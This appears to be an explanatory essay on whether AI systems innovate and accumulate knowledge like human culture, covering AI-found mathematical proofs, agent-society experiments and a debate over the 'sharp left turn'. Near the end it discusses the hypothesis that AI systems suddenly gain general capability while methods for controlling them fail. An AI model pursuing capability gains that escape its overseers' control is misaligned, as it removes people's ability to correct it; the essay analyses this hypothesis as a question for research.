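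Joining an old method to a difficult new step is a combination with some invention in it. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, says that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the result far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. People contributed little to it. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into 73,000 lines of computer-checkable code, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. Two rival companies' models reached similar proofs within hours of each other, which also fits the earlier evidence that different models produce similar ideas.

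### The Riemann hypothesis and a strange new code

People contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from its expected value by much more than the square root of n. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. Mathematicians could already prove a similar statement in a simpler setting with an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which counts how many times over a function is zero at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros.

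Alpöge says he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and that he chose the advanced setting that resembled it. In that setting, a long chain of standard constructions called theta lifts could replace the repeated zeros. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, near the end, got far ahead of Alpöge. The argument combines existing mathematics on a huge scale. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in it. A model trained on all of that work has an obvious advantage over a person who has read some of it, which is roughly what Farrell and colleagues had hoped for.

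The best candidate for a novel invention is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, one standard technique already gives the best approximate answer that any fast algorithm could find (unless P = NP, in which case fast exact algorithms exist). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages reproduced by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she says that the proof introduces a completely new code, a scheme for writing information with built-in redundancy. Earlier work had used the long code and the short code, and Moshkovitz called the new one "some alien craziness". She suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, so the invention may turn out to be unnecessary, but it is hard to describe it as something the model picked up from its training text.

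Even this proof is consistent with Lewis and Laland's rule that nobody makes a complex trait from nothing, because it builds on much earlier work. But if AI systems can keep producing parts as elaborate as a new code, novel invention would matter more than it did in the simulation, where the simple seeds soon ran out. Each new part would also give the other two processes new material.

In another case, the experts' consensus was wrong. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps, where ω is 3 for the school method. Volker Strassen lowered ω to 2.81 in the late 1960s, and others lowered it further. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that the true value was 2, so a machine that only summarised what people had written would probably have given 2 as the answer. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recounts that OpenAI published a method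 with ω = 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better.

So the prediction that large models would not become innovators has failed, at least in mathematics, but the theory behind it has held up better. Yiu and colleagues were writing about models that learn from text and images alone, and they acknowledged that systems trained by reinforcement learning might come closer to seeking the truth. Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let them run programs and test what they write. A proof checker can show a model that its guess is wrong, which is what Yiu and colleagues said innovation needs, though they had in mind tests against the external world.

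### Knowing where to look

Imitation may also help innovation more than the contrast between them suggests. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) point out that most models of cultural evolution treat new ideas as more or less random variation. They built a model in which inventors can learn what sort of thing tends to work.

Everyone in the model starts with six basic items, such as a stone or a branch, and tries to make new items by combining up to three at a time. Most combinations do nothing. If order doesn't matter and no item appears twice, six items allow 41 combinations, 50 items allow 20,875 and 100 items allow 166,750. A population that guesses at random therefore finds new items more slowly as it accumulates them, because the useful combinations get harder to find among the useless ones.

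Some inventors have a small neural network that learns from every successful recipe they know and places items with similar uses close together. If red paint goes with a log, and blue paint has appeared in similar recipes to red paint, the inventor becomes more likely to try blue paint with a log. Inventors can also copy recipes from the most successful member of the population. When an inventor dies, the offspring of a more successful inventor replaces it. The offspring inherits the trained network but only the six basic items, much as a new AI instance starts out.

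Guidance from this knowledge enlarged the population's repertoire by about as much as copying did. With both, the repertoire was roughly twice as large as with copying alone, because every copied recipe was also training data for the network, so more copying improved its guesses. In this model, an excellent transmitter becomes a better innovator, whereas Gopnik and her co-authors expected it only to help other innovators.

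Yaman and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,243 people. Some saw pictures of real objects, and others saw abstract symbols that obeyed the same rules. The people who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from one another. People who know what stones and branches are for can rule out most possibilities before they begin. The networks in the simulation ended up grouping the items in much the same way as Sentence-BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text. This at least suggests that text contains the kind of knowledge that guided the search.

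Similarity is a good guide when the next discovery resembles the last one, but the teapot test shows that it misleads when the answer is an object that nobody associates with the problem. The simulation's recipes had regularities that the network could find. In a field where the important discoveries break the pattern, though, a strong sense of what usually works could keep everyone looking in the same wrong place, and a population of similar models would be especially prone to this.

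### When checking is cheap

Mathematicians and computer scientists can afford a great many wrong guesses. Suppose that each attempt at a problem costs g to make and c to check, and succeeds with probability s. On average it takes 1/s attempts to get one success, so a discovery costs

(g + c)/s

Suppose, with made-up figures, that each attempt costs $10 and one in a thousand succeeds. A discovery then costs $11,000 if each check costs $1, and about $20 million if each check is a $20,000 experiment. Better judgment about where to look, of the kind Yaman and colleagues modelled, raises the success rate s, and a tenfold rise cuts either total to a tenth. But s would have to rise about 1,800-fold in the field with expensive experiments to bring the cost of a discovery there down to $11,000.

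Checks also have to be accurate. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, a checker that wrongly approves 5% of bad attempts will approve about 50 of them for every good one, so anyone who built on the approved results would mostly be building on mistakes.

For mathematics there is Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof has to follow from fixed logical rules. A small program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about a Lean proof:

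- Does the formal statement mean what the informal one does?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Only the first of these really needs a mathematician, and it concerns the statement, which is usually short, and not the proof.

Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all of it, ran it through the kernel again and had a second, independently written kernel check the 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on. The results, available the day after Alpöge's announcement, showed no errors. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. Without such a checker,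 nobody could have rewritten the proof so drastically in a few days and known that it was still complete.

Ordinary mathematical writing does not get this treatment. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a similar difference in the AI companies' papers, where no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, but several without one had. The models evidently do produce false proofs, which Lean rejects.

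Easy checking also helps during training, since a developer can reward a model for every proof that passes. The model then starts its next search with better guesses. This is probably much of the reason AI systems became innovative in mathematics before they did in fields where checking a result takes months.

### What if people leave the creative work to AI?

The AI systems that produced the proofs above did their own searching. In Zhong and colleagues' model, people use AI for creative work, but the AI makes no discoveries of its own. It only reduces the shortfall α and the dispersion β of people's copying.

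With the starting values (α = 1, β = 0.5 and 1,000 learners), Henrich's formula shows why people who only took advice from AI overtook heavy users after 18 generations. Average skill rises by 2.74 per generation without AI and by 2.76 with advice, so advice makes almost no difference to long-run progress. Heavy use halves α and β, which reduces the rise to 1.37. Heavy users still do better at first because each of them gets closer to the best person's level.

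These starting values describe an easy skill, one that a population of only about four could sustain. Zhong and colleagues derive a general condition for AI use to slow a population down. If it cuts the shortfall by a share D_α and the dispersion by a share D_β, progress slows when

D_β/D_α > α/(β(0.577 + ln N))

The right-hand side is 0.27 for the starting values, which describe an easy skill, and 0.94 for a harder skill with α/β = 7. If AI cuts the shortfall by 50% and the dispersion by 40%, the ratio on the left is 0.8. The easy skill then improves about a third more slowly than without AI, and the harder one improves about twice as fast. For a skill so hard that 1,000 people are losing it, halving both parameters would halve the speed of the decline. The worry about heavy reliance therefore applies mainly to skills that people already have well enough to keep improving.

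Individuals have little reason to limit their use, though. When people could learn from anyone, heavy use replaced light use because each heavy user had better results than the light users nearby. Light use won only if people learned mostly within their own groups (for more than about 90% of their contacts in one set of simulations), which gave a group of light users time to pull ahead before heavy use spread into it.

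Zhong and colleagues say that the model has little direct empirical support, and that people with AI might get through generations of learning faster. If heavy AI use halved the progress per generation but doubled the number of generations per year, the effects would cancel out. The model also doesn't account for people copying AI work, which will often be the best example to copy once AI systems produce better work than any person.

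### Where is innovation still the bottleneck?

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, new results now arrive faster than people can understand them. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI's help. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with three AI models. Within two days it had reached 265 pages, but thirteen steps of the argument were still taken on trust. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

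Programming is similar when a test can measure the result, because agents can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. Zhong and colleagues likewise expect AI to speed people up on problems with a defined goal, but they think heavy use is risky on open-ended ones.

In laboratory science, an AI system may well think of more experiments than anyone can run, but an idea becomes a usable trait only after somebody has tested it. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a week, a model that proposes a thousand instead of a hundred helps only if its best ten are better. Innovation there is still slow because too few tests can be run. Philosophy, business strategy and the arts have no agreed test, so progress depends on good judgment about what to keep, and there is much less evidence that AI systems have such judgment.

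The same goes for choosing problems. Riemann, Valiant and the others posed the questions that AI systems answered this year, and in most cases people had spent decades establishing that the answers would matter. Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is worth proving. Moshkovitz thinks mathematics could become "heavenly" for people who have their own creative ideas and can leave AI to check them and work them out.

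## What happens when AI agents build on each other's work?

An AI system that solves a hard problem has innovated, but knowledge accumulates only if another system takes up the result and improves on it. Researchers have built small societies of AI agents to test whether this happens. The natural comparison is with a single agent that works for as long as all the generations combined. That agent keeps its earlier findings without any copying, so a chain of agents must gain something beyond access to earlier findings to outperform it.

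### Several short lives or one long one

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, made this comparison with small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The networks started from random weights, so they contained no prior information about the answers. In one task, an agent had to guess the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to visit goals on a small grid in the right order while seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route between cities with only partial information about their locations.

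Cook and colleagues first trained agents to learn from others. Each agent could watch a demonstrator that had access to the answers but made mistakes. The demonstrator was always in view on the first trial, then less and less often, and was absent on the last. They then tested the agents on new sequences, with the best agent of each generation as the demonstrator for the next. Each generation had the same weights but started with an empty memory, much like a new instance of a language model.

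On the digit and grid tasks, later generations did better than a single agent with the same total number of trials. The route task is weaker evidence because Cook and colleagues could compare the generations only with a short-lived agent. The agent meant to have one long life made no real progress in training.

Agents trained with very accurate demonstrators relied on them and explored too little, so they improved less from one generation to the next. When the demonstrators were very erratic, agents never learned to make use of others. This fits Henrich's model, in which perfect copying stops progress unless learners also try something new.

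In a second set of experiments, each generation was a whole training run. A new network started from random weights and trained alongside a finished one that it could watch. On the digit task, the second generation outperformed a single network that had trained for five times as long. The single network had settled too soon on behavior it learned early in training. Resetting its last two layers helped, even with no predecessor to watch, but combining resets with learning from a predecessor worked best. Part of a new generation's advantage therefore comes from discarding earlier learning, which a single agent could also do through resets.

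The chain and the single agent also did not receive quite equal amounts of experience. Cook and colleagues count a chain's experience as the number of generations times the length of one lifetime, which leaves out any other agents that learn in parallel within a generation. Only the best agent in each generation becomes the next demonstrator, so the chain benefits from selection that the single agent did not have.

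How far can such a chain go? Suppose that each agent takes over a share p of its predecessor's skill and adds a fixed amount A during its own life. Skill stops rising when S = pS + A, which gives

S = A/(1 − p)

The chain levels off at twice what one agent could learn alone when p = 0.5, ten times when p = 0.9, and twenty times when p = 0.95. Improving copying therefore matters far more when copying is already good. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model that limits how much each learner can tell the next. In that model, a difference of a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge accumulates or levels off.

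### Messages, rewrites and advice

People can pass on a lot in a short message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, each with two lives and a message to leave for the next player. The chains improved nearly as well as individuals with unlimited lives, so the messages must have kept most of what mattered. The 2026 paper uses a similar design for AI agents and checks what they pass on against the known rules of the task. As its title implies, an agent whose turn ends before it has worked out the rules has little to hand over.

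Repeated rewriting can destroy knowledge. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skill files thirty times with no feedback on whether the files still worked. Average performance fell from the first round. On two of the three benchmarks, models did about as well with the final versions as with no skill file. The rewrites tended to drop the kind of content that models rarely write, and restoring it recovered more performance than restoring the other lost content. Tao and colleagues' skills improved with rewriting, probably because agents tested the new versions.

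However, selection is easy to confuse with drift. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game where they could donate to one another for ten generations. The top half of each generation survived and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Without a control group whose survivors are picked at random, it is impossible to tell whether strategies spread because they succeeded or because newcomers drifted towards behaviour the model tends to produce anyway.

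### Notes that outlive their authors

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they have to find food and can spend energy to produce offspring. Each agent is a language model with 32 billion weights that lives for at most 100 steps and can carry 250 tokens of notes from one step to the next. Agents can message others nearby and leave artifacts, texts that remain after their author dies. Any agent that finds an artifact can read, edit or destroy it.

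The researchers started each run with 20 agents and let it continue for up to 3,000 steps or until everyone was dead. They tried eight versions of the world, with five runs each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent | Complexity of artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Nobody can read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
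| Plenty of food, longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |

In the standard world, agents kept extending earlier artifacts, and the longest line of descent averaged 175 links. One line began with notes about first meetings and led through project proposals to an energy-sharing protocol and a master plan. When agents could write artifacts but not read them, the lines stayed short, even though the agents could still message each other. They developed norms through these conversations but had no lasting record of those norms.

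Some of this follows from the definition of a descendant. A text counted as one only if its author had reused or referred to earlier texts, and authors who can't see earlier texts will rarely do that. The comparison with plentiful food is also unclear, because populations with plentiful food died out much sooner. Their longest lines averaged 102 links, which the researchers take as a sign that agents rarely built on earlier work. But relative to the length of the runs, these lines grew faster, adding about one link every four steps, compared with one every nine or ten in the standard world.

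Software calculated the complexity score from vocabulary, sentence structure and how hard the text was to compress or predict, none of which measures usefulness. Agents instructed to be creative scored highest, but their populations lasted barely longer than a single life, so many generations of improvement can't explain their score.

Claude models judged novelty and traced ancestry. They gave the note "Hello, I'm alive!" the maximum novelty score of 5, presumably because it was among the first. An "energy share hub" that agents could supposedly activate to transfer energy got a 4, although the world had no action for activating anything. Agents also wrote manifestos, guidelines and collaboration wikis, all of which must have appeared many times in the underlying model's training data.

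Survival is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a text. On average, populations that couldn't read artifacts survived about a third longer than standard populations. The researchers suspect that agents coped better when they had less to think about. Five runs per version is too few to be sure of the difference, but the results show no sign that inherited texts helped agents survive.

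Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, made inheritance harder by letting the texts in a shared store decay. Their three agents had no memory between turns, so information lasted only if they wrote it to the store and kept rewriting it. They did so without instructions, and their stories stayed coherent for longer than the decaying store alone could explain. In Lewis and Laland's terms, the agents offset a high loss rate by copying constantly. This is evidence of persistence, but the experiment had no task that could show improvement.

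Pal, Wang and Buehler used a simulator to test whether what agents build is useful. In their benchmark, which Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) summarises, hundreds of initially identical agents build devices and write the programs that control them. The experimenters then remove the agents and test whether the devices keep working under disturbances the builders never saw, so an impressive description doesn't affect the result.

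These societies built a wider and more resilient range of devices than agents that searched separately and kept only their best results. Separate search remained competitive for finding the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that interaction helps most with "building and maintaining a technological ecology". In Henrich's model, learners who copy the best person should eventually outperform separate learners on the best result too. One possible reason this may not happen is that agents that see each other's work tend to converge on one approach, as Virk and colleagues found with research agents.

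Agents in SwarmWorld mostly began reusing a technology after coming across it in the world rather than after hearing about it. They could also run an inherited program unchanged, so the part that matters, the program itself, is copied exactly. A population that relies on messages lacks this exact copying.

### Inventing is harder than inheriting

Some agents can inherit things they couldn't have invented. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other had the list of remedies, and every character they exchanged used up time. Under this pressure, strong models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 invented compressed languages that people couldn't understand, but weaker open models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B didn't.

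The researchers then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could see several rounds of messages and the actions that went with them, but not the discussions where the original pair had agreed on what their words meant. Newcomers, including those built on weaker models, still learned the language. They asked questions, mostly about terms whose meaning they couldn't work out from their parts, and asked fewer when they had seen more rounds.

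The models' existing knowledge is less of a problem here than in the other language-model experiments. In early trials with a realistic medical emergency, the models relied on what they knew about medicine, so the later version used an alien patient. The list of remedies also changed every round. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions, but it compared each one with a known correct treatment, so the scores depend much less on the model's taste than novelty scores do.

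The result resembles the spread of string-pulling among bumblebees. If a few strong models can innovate for many weak ones, far fewer agents may be able to invent something than to use it. A company could use an expensive model to make discoveries and a far larger population of cheap ones to apply them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see potential for cumulative cultural evolution in this. But the language would become cumulative culture only if newcomers also improved it and their successors learned the improved version.

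### Which discoveries are worth sharing?

Agents that share their discoveries need a rule for who hears about what. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, tested such rules on a version of the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to make new elements, such as steam from water and fire, up to a total of 720. Ten agents each made one attempt per step for 150 steps. An agent that received a recipe could use the elements in it for one step, but could keep only elements it made itself. The score was the number of different elements the group had made.

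A language model wrote programs to decide which recipes went to whom. Over 200 rounds, the researchers saved and tested the programs and had the model improve the better ones or try something different. They repeated the search five times. The winning programs beat the best of the standard arrangements, which included fixed pairs and a random network, by 33% on average and by 37% at best.

To find out why, Colas and colleagues replayed the best programs with the same senders, receivers and timing but with randomly chosen recipes. The average score fell from 88 to 67, about what ten agents achieved without sharing. The amount that agents shared made no difference, so all the benefit came from choosing the right recipes to share.

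The best programs shared recent discoveries, especially with agents that had both ingredients and could use the discoveries immediately. Some favoured elements that few agents had. One shared failed combinations, but only with agents that could try them. Several divided the agents into groups that explored different branches, and some of these programs later increased sharing between groups.

Good sharing rules helped more in larger groups. They outperformed standard arrangements by 17% with six agents and by 49% with twenty. Each agent could take in at most 20 recipes per step, so choosing well mattered more in a larger group, where there were more recipes to choose from. The programs could also see what every agent knew. A company that runs all the agents could arrange this, but nobody can do it for a human society.

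These results come mainly from simple simulated players designed to imitate human choices. When Colas and colleagues used language models as players, the programs still helped, but only by 16%. One possible reason is that the models could already produce many of the recipes, which follow common sense and are listed online, so they gained less from other agents' discoveries.

All the comparisons were between groups. Ten agents with 150 attempts each have 1,500 attempts in total. A single agent with 1,500 attempts might well do better, because it would never have to remake something another agent had already made, though it would take ten times as long if each attempt took the same time.

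### Would one agent with the same budget do as well?

On single tasks, one agent usually does at least as well as a team with the same token limit. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared one agent with a team in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The team had a coordinator, an agent for the database and an adviser on company policy. Both had the same limit on tokens written per conversation. Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb, that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, predicted a benefit in two cases. The team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

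Tran and Kiela got a similar result in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which used questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave single agents and debating teams the same number of tokens to think with. According to the averages reported in *PACE* (2026), the single agent led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000. Debate led by 7.7 points with 100 tokens, but that limit cut both sides' reasoning short.

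Neither experiment involved inheritance, and everything relevant fitted into one agent's context. The case for a chain of agents is stronger when a project is too long for one context, or when one agent gets stuck in its first approach, as Cook and colleagues' single networks did. A group also finishes sooner. But TerraLingua had no task on which a single agent could have competed, and SwarmWorld's societies did not clearly outperform the best single device. So there is little evidence so far that societies of language models discover things that one agent couldn't have found with the same computing power.

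### When people inherit from machines

AI discoveries can also enter human culture. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people for a game in which players choose ten moves through a network of points. The best strategy is to accept early losses that lead to moves worth 400 points each, but people dislike doing this. In 15 human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy.

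Another 15 populations had three machine players among the eight members of their first generation. The machines had practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people needed to practise on six. Each later generation consisted of eight people, who saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They didn't know which players were machines, but 90% of the second generation picked one. The networks were always new, so people had to learn the general strategy instead of memorising moves.

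At least one person in each of the 15 populations learned the strategy from the machines, and in nine populations it survived to the end, three human generations later. On average, about 16% of the populations that still had the strategy lost it each generation. At that rate, half would lose it roughly every four generations. The lead over the human-only populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last. People were far better at preserving the machines' discovery than they would have been at making it themselves, but they couldn't improve the strategy because it was already the best one.

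Brinkmann and colleagues then simulated strategies of varying difficulty. Machines made a lasting difference only when a strategy was hard for people to discover, easy enough to pass on, and visibly better than the alternatives. When learners chose at random whom to copy, the benefit of machines disappeared.

The strategy in the experiment can be stated in one sentence, and between 30% and 50% of people in the mixed populations could describe it. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has so far not given biologists new intuitions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be another example. A computer can store such results exactly, but if people can't learn them, only other AI systems will be able to build on them.

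## Have AI systems already passed the step that separated humans from apes?

If AI systems build on discoveries that people can't learn, they will have knowledge that outlives its discoverer and grows from one generation to the next, which apes lack. Humans pulled far ahead of other apes once they had this kind of knowledge. AI safety researchers have long argued about whether AI systems already have it and whether they are due for a similar jump.

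Much of the argument concerns Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" hypothesis. It predicts that AI systems will suddenly become much more generally capable, and that methods for controlling them will fail at the same time. Its supporters often cite human evolution as a precedent for the sudden rise in ability.

### Does AI need to learn from others?

Caleb Ontiveros started from the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, which models brain size and reliance on social learning as evolving together. In that model, their growth becomes runaway only under four conditions. The species has to copy very accurately, its environment has to reward knowledge enough to support bigger brains, and the best-informed individuals can't have far more offspring than everyone else. Individuals also have to discover a moderate amount alone, because too little discovery leaves nothing worth copying and too much leaves little reason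 to copy. Ontiveros concluded that AI was held back by its capacity for individual discovery and would advance very fast once that capacity crossed a threshold.

AI developed in a different order from the one Ontiveros described. Language models first imitated an enormous amount of human text, and developers trained them heavily by trial and error only later. But Ontiveros seems to have been right about what was missing, because once AI systems could make discoveries in mathematics, results came very fast. The number of results doesn't show, however, whether later ones build on earlier ones.

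Rohin Shah doubted that AI would have to follow the human route. In the model, a brain's cost rises with the square of its size. If there are 100 things to discover and each takes one unit of brain, a single brain that discovers everything costs 100², or 10,000. A hundred brains that each discover one thing, with two spare units for learning from the others, cost 3² each, or 900 in total, so social learning greatly reduces the cost. Shah expected an AI system's cost to rise only in proportion to its size, so that one large system would cost 100 and a hundred small ones with the same spare units would cost 300. The large system also need not grow old and die. Shah still expected AI to learn from people, because people already know so much.

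The assumption about cost is doubtful for training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common guide to spending a training budget, a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the amount of data, which takes four times the computing. Cost therefore rises roughly with the square of size, as it does for the brains in the model. Developers still prefer one large model because a thousand small ones would each be less capable and couldn't easily combine what they had learned. Shah's conclusion is therefore better supported than the reason for it, and it also fits the experiments in which a single agent usually did as well as a team with the same budget.

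As for death, Shah's point applies to weights, which can sit on a disk forever. Instances are much more like mortal animals.

### Culture at 100,000 times the speed of genes

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that AI development never had the problem that culture solved for humans. An animal learns throughout its life, and then it dies and nearly all of that learning is lost. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Human culture saved part of what each generation had learned, and Pope estimated how much difference this made:

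1. Suppose that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each brain then makes about 1.26 billion updates per generation.
2. In the same time, natural selection updates the species' genes once.
3. If one in 10,000 of the brain's updates survives in the culture, that is about 126,000 updates per generation.

Culture therefore accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope thinks this estimate is conservative, because a brain probably gains more information from one update than a species does from one round of selection.

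The premise that culture made the difference has good support. In *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna attribute human cleverness to generations of sharing information rather than to raw brainpower. A reader commenting on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* cites tests, described in one of Henrich's books, in which young children did better than young chimpanzees only on tasks they could solve by imitation.

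According to Pope, AI developers don't run millions of short-lived learners, delete them all and keep one small adjustment. They put their computing into a single large model, and every step of training changes weights that they keep. Pope doubted that all the computing OpenAI had used to tune GPT-4's design and training even equalled the final training run. Since there is no enormous waste to end, he sees no reason to expect a jump like the human one. (He does allow that AI progress could accelerate in other ways, for example if AI systems do AI research.)

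The guess about GPT-4 doesn't seem to describe the industry today. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up a minority of research computing, though it had data for only three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and researchers keep the lessons from those. Even if they kept nothing and the final run used only a tenth of the computing, ending that waste would speed up learning tenfold, which is one ten-thousandth of Pope's factor for culture.

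Companies also waste some work when they train a new model from scratch. Pope responds that each leading model takes several times as much computing as the one before. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, and if each takes three times as much, they used half as much. So even perfect reuse of that earlier work would be a fairly modest improvement.

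### Why didn't other animals take off?

Pope's estimate fits chimpanzees poorly. If they save only a hundredth as much of their learning as humans do, or one update in a million, the same arithmetic implies that their culture should still change about 1,000 times as fast as their genes. Yet chimpanzee traditions hardly accumulate.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes. Young animals copy their parents, a mother's hormones affect her embryos, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. Such channels evolved again and again because they are useful. Kulveit therefore doubts that an enormous benefit went unused for hundreds of millions of years until one species could pass on a bit more.

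Pope replied that the other channels are roughly full. They give each generation the same fixed head start over a generation that inherits only genes, while human culture can keep growing. A species with only the other channels is like the chain of learners whose skill levels off because each learns only part of what its predecessor knew.

This solves the chimpanzee problem, but it makes the factor of 100,000 less informative. The factor describes how fast culture can grow once its growth is sustained. It doesn't explain why only human culture reached that point, which Pope says he wasn't trying to explain.

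Kulveit suspects that the step separating humans from apes was a threshold in how culture spreads. A cultural trait spreads if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other on average, just as a virus causes an epidemic if each infected person infects more than one other. This is the condition np > 1 in Enquist and colleagues' model. Two species with very similar brains could have quite different futures if only one of them had passed the threshold.

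Kulveit mentions two things that may have pushed humans over the threshold, the demands of living in large groups and "self-domestication", in which people evolved to be less aggressive and more cooperative. Language is also a candidate. To show why the cause matters, Kulveit imagines a world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that greatly improves their chances of surviving and reproducing. Apes there might easily be able to remember the string but would get no benefit until one of them found it by chance. If language was anything like the spell, humans crossed the threshold because of a particular discovery, and better copying came later. AI systems could then be one discovery away from a similar jump even though they already copy perfectly. Kulveit claims only that nobody knows enough to rule this out.

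Perfect copying also helps only a species that can use what it inherits. Another reader in the *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* discussion imagines meerkats that inherit everything their ancestors ever learned, and suggests they might be 30% better at living like meerkats. The reader calls the level such a species would eventually reach its "knowledge ceiling", and asks whether the ceiling rose smoothly as our ancestors evolved. If it rose abruptly, individual intelligence mattered more than Pope allows. AI systems that could recite every theorem but prove nothing new would be in the meerkats' position. This year's proofs show that AI systems have a far higher ceiling, at least in mathematics.

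The dates are also a problem for Pope's account. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so for 96% of our species' history people had culture but lived as hunter-gatherers. A reader of Pope's essay counts two jumps, the first when humans became much more capable than their relatives and the second when farming societies became much more capable than other humans. Pope's account may explain the first jump, but the second needs another cause. One possibility, based on Henrich's model, is that farming supported far more people who could learn from each other. AI systems could therefore have passed the step that separated humans from apes and still have a second jump ahead.

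### Is one jump evidence for another?

Pope wrote that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, forecasters shouldn't use evolution even as an illustration. He gave the example of a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions.

Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and the two debated the question in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Mowshowitz argued that explaining one jump doesn't rule out others with different causes. He also argued that Pope's standard would eliminate most arguments from history, because historical cases always differ from the present in some way. He considered even the example of the clown car company informative, because if such a company had come to dominate the market, people should trust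 carmakers less.

In reply, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. If the human jump was certain with that tendency and impossible without it, observing the jump should raise their estimate to 100%. Pope argues that evolution's wastefulness made the jump certain either way, so the estimate should stay at 20%. Mowshowitz accepts that an inevitable outcome is no evidence, but doubts that most people would have found this one obvious before they knew the result.

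Kulveit's doubts about the history suggest a number in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Pope is right about the cause, and that if he is wrong, the human jump had only a 10% chance of happening without a general tendency. The jump's overall chance without such a tendency was then 55%, so observing it should raise your 20% to about 31%. On these made-up but reasonable numbers, human evolution is weak evidence that AI could make a sudden jump. Evidence about how AI systems keep and lose knowledge today should count for more.

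### How much do deployed instances throw away?

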